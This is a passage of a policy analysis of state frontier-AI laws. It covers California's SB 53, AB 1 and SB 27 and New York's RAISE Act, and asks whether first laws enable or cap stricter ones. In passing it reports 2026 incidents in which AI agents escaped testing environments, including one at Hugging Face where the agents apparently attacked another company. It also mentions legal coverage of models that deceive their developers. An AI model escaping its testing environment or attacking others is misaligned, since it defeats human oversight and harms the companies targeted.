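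The exemption for smaller models shows a less obvious way a first law can limit later ones. State legislators adopted a computing threshold to decide which companies should publish safety plans, a purpose for which a rough measure does little harm. AB 1 and SB 27 lower SB 53's figure tenfold but keep the same kind of test. A rough measure does much more harm in a rule meant to slow research, because the companies affected have a strong reason to stay below the threshold.

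The April start date may be unrealistic too. It falls 115 days after the bill's introduction, while SB 53 took 249 days from introduction to final vote. California laws normally take effect the following January unless two-thirds of each chamber (54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate) approve an urgency clause. SB 53 got 59 and 29 votes, but it was a far less demanding bill.

#### SB 11 and SB 13

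Mowshowitz says SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium and thinks SB 13 would build on AB 1. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that probably includes both. The package would temporarily ban self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans. SB 53 provides no basis for a moratorium, but proposing one could still help the other bills by making them look moderate.

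#### The sponsors

Newsweek reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project sponsor both AB 1 and SB 27. Mowshowitz also lists the attorney general as a formal co-sponsor of both bills, and says the attorney general sponsors only a handful of bills a year. Bauer-Kahan's page names only the two advocacy groups as sponsors of AB 1, though Bonta publicly backed the bill.

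Encode and the Secure AI Project had also helped write SB 53, and Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee that added audits to it in July 2025. The modest law therefore left behind people who knew exactly which provisions it had lost. Those who see a modest law as a floor for stricter ones usually stress definitions and agencies, but an experienced coalition may be just as useful for passing a second law.

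Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author of AB 1. His support could matter more than another advocacy group's, because the speaker appoints the Assembly's committee chairs, and an Assembly committee removed the audit requirement from SB 53.

### How SB 53 has worked in practice

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 with Scott Singer as lead writer, was published a little over ten months after the law took effect. It describes the law as a response to a dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, and if they wait, people may be exposed to serious harm. SB 53 was meant to produce evidence in the meantime by making companies disclose their practices and letting officials check them.

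By this standard, the law's first year was disappointing in at least one respect. Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, met the threshold for a mandatory report. Much of what the public knows about them comes from companies' voluntary disclosures.

The gap comes from SB 53's definitions. Nobody seems to have been physically hurt in the Hugging Face incident, so it probably did not count as a reportable loss of control. The law also covers models that deceive their developers, but it excludes behavior in tests designed to provoke deception, and the agents had escaped from a testing environment. Lawyers could argue about whether that exclusion still applies once a model is attacking another company. If it is debatable whether one of the year's most alarming incidents had to be reported, the law is not collecting the evidence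 it was meant to.

Legislators do not seem to have learned of SB 53's weaknesses from official reports, which undercuts one premise of the floor argument. The weaknesses became obvious when incidents happened that the law barely covered. Amending a statute with a known gap is still easier than writing the first law on a subject, because the sponsor can point to a clause and propose a replacement.

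Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers also leave some basic questions open, such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. They call SB 53 a critical first step but write that it should not be "the final chapter." In their view, California needs stronger outside evaluation, better information on serious incidents and an answer to recursive self-improvement. AB 1 addresses all three, but it appeared less than four weeks after their piece, so the overlap probably reflects a shared view of what is missing more than direct influence.

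The report is, unsurprisingly, favorable to SB 53. Two of its writers, Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also worked on the 2025 expert report behind the law, and Cuéllar now works at Anthropic. The newer report is mainly meant to guide officials, so it is better evidence of what remains undecided than of what the law has achieved.

On agencies, the floor argument has some support in California and less in New York. California's Office of Emergency Services helped prepare the November recommendations, and Michael Chen, one of the Carnegie writers, has since joined it. AB 1 and SB 27 would both give that office new powers instead of creating a new regulator. Spangler reports that New York's AI oversight office announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026. If DIGIT is that office, as seems likely, the RAISE Act 2.0 would give a newly opened agency the power to restrict the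 world's largest AI companies.

### Incidents or precedent?

The incidents of 2026 might explain the stricter bills even if earlier laws had no effect. The sponsors' statements mostly support this explanation. Gounardes cited "frightening new headlines," and Newsom's office cited dozens of cases in which models had escaped testing environments. Mowshowitz wrote that SB 27 would have been far outside the range of acceptable proposals a year earlier, but that this range had been "overcome by events."

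The timing supports this explanation for the most novel clauses. No state frontier law had limited computing power for research or imposed a waiting period on internal use. Lifland and colleagues had written about both ideas by August, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently endorsed a waiting period. SB 27's central provisions therefore came from that year's debate about slowing AI down, and SB 53 contributed little beyond some vocabulary and an agency.

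New York's experience with its own law can't have contributed much either. The amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no company had to comply with it yet when Gounardes proposed its successor.

Incidents explain less about the push for outside checks, because legislators were already adding them to the first laws before the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. Illinois's legislature passed its audit requirement that May, and Gounardes introduced his own audit bill the same month. Other incidents or general progress in AI may have influenced them.

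Incidents also do not determine the form of a response. Legislators frightened by escaped agents could have written a new licensing system or copied SB 1047. Bauer-Kahan instead wrote AB 1 as an amendment to SB 53, and several of its changes correct particular limits in that law. The incidents probably explain why she could propose so much in December 2026, but much of the bill's form comes from SB 53.

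A better test would compare states with and without a frontier law after the same incidents. If incidents alone mattered, states such as Washington or Massachusetts should produce equally strict bills in 2027. If existing laws help, the strict bills should cluster in California, New York and Illinois. But that clustering could also occur because California and New York are the states most willing to regulate AI, with or without a first law.

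Company behavior so far gives the ceiling argument little support, though it is early. Newsweek reports that Microsoft published a paper calling for legal limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities and for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research. Mowshowitz lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcomed one or both of the California bills, but they spoke for themselves, and one OpenAI employee had doubts about the computing cap. The trade associations that fought SB 53 could still defend it as the reasonable standard once committees take up AB 1. They could also ask Congress to override state laws altogether.

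SB 53 did not stop California legislators from proposing stricter rules within 15 months. That counts against the prediction that a state will leave its first law alone, but the ceiling argument mainly concerns what happens to a strict bill after it is introduced. SB 53 lost its audit clause in a spending committee. The RAISE Act kept its release ban through votes in both chambers and for another six months, until Hochul negotiated it away.
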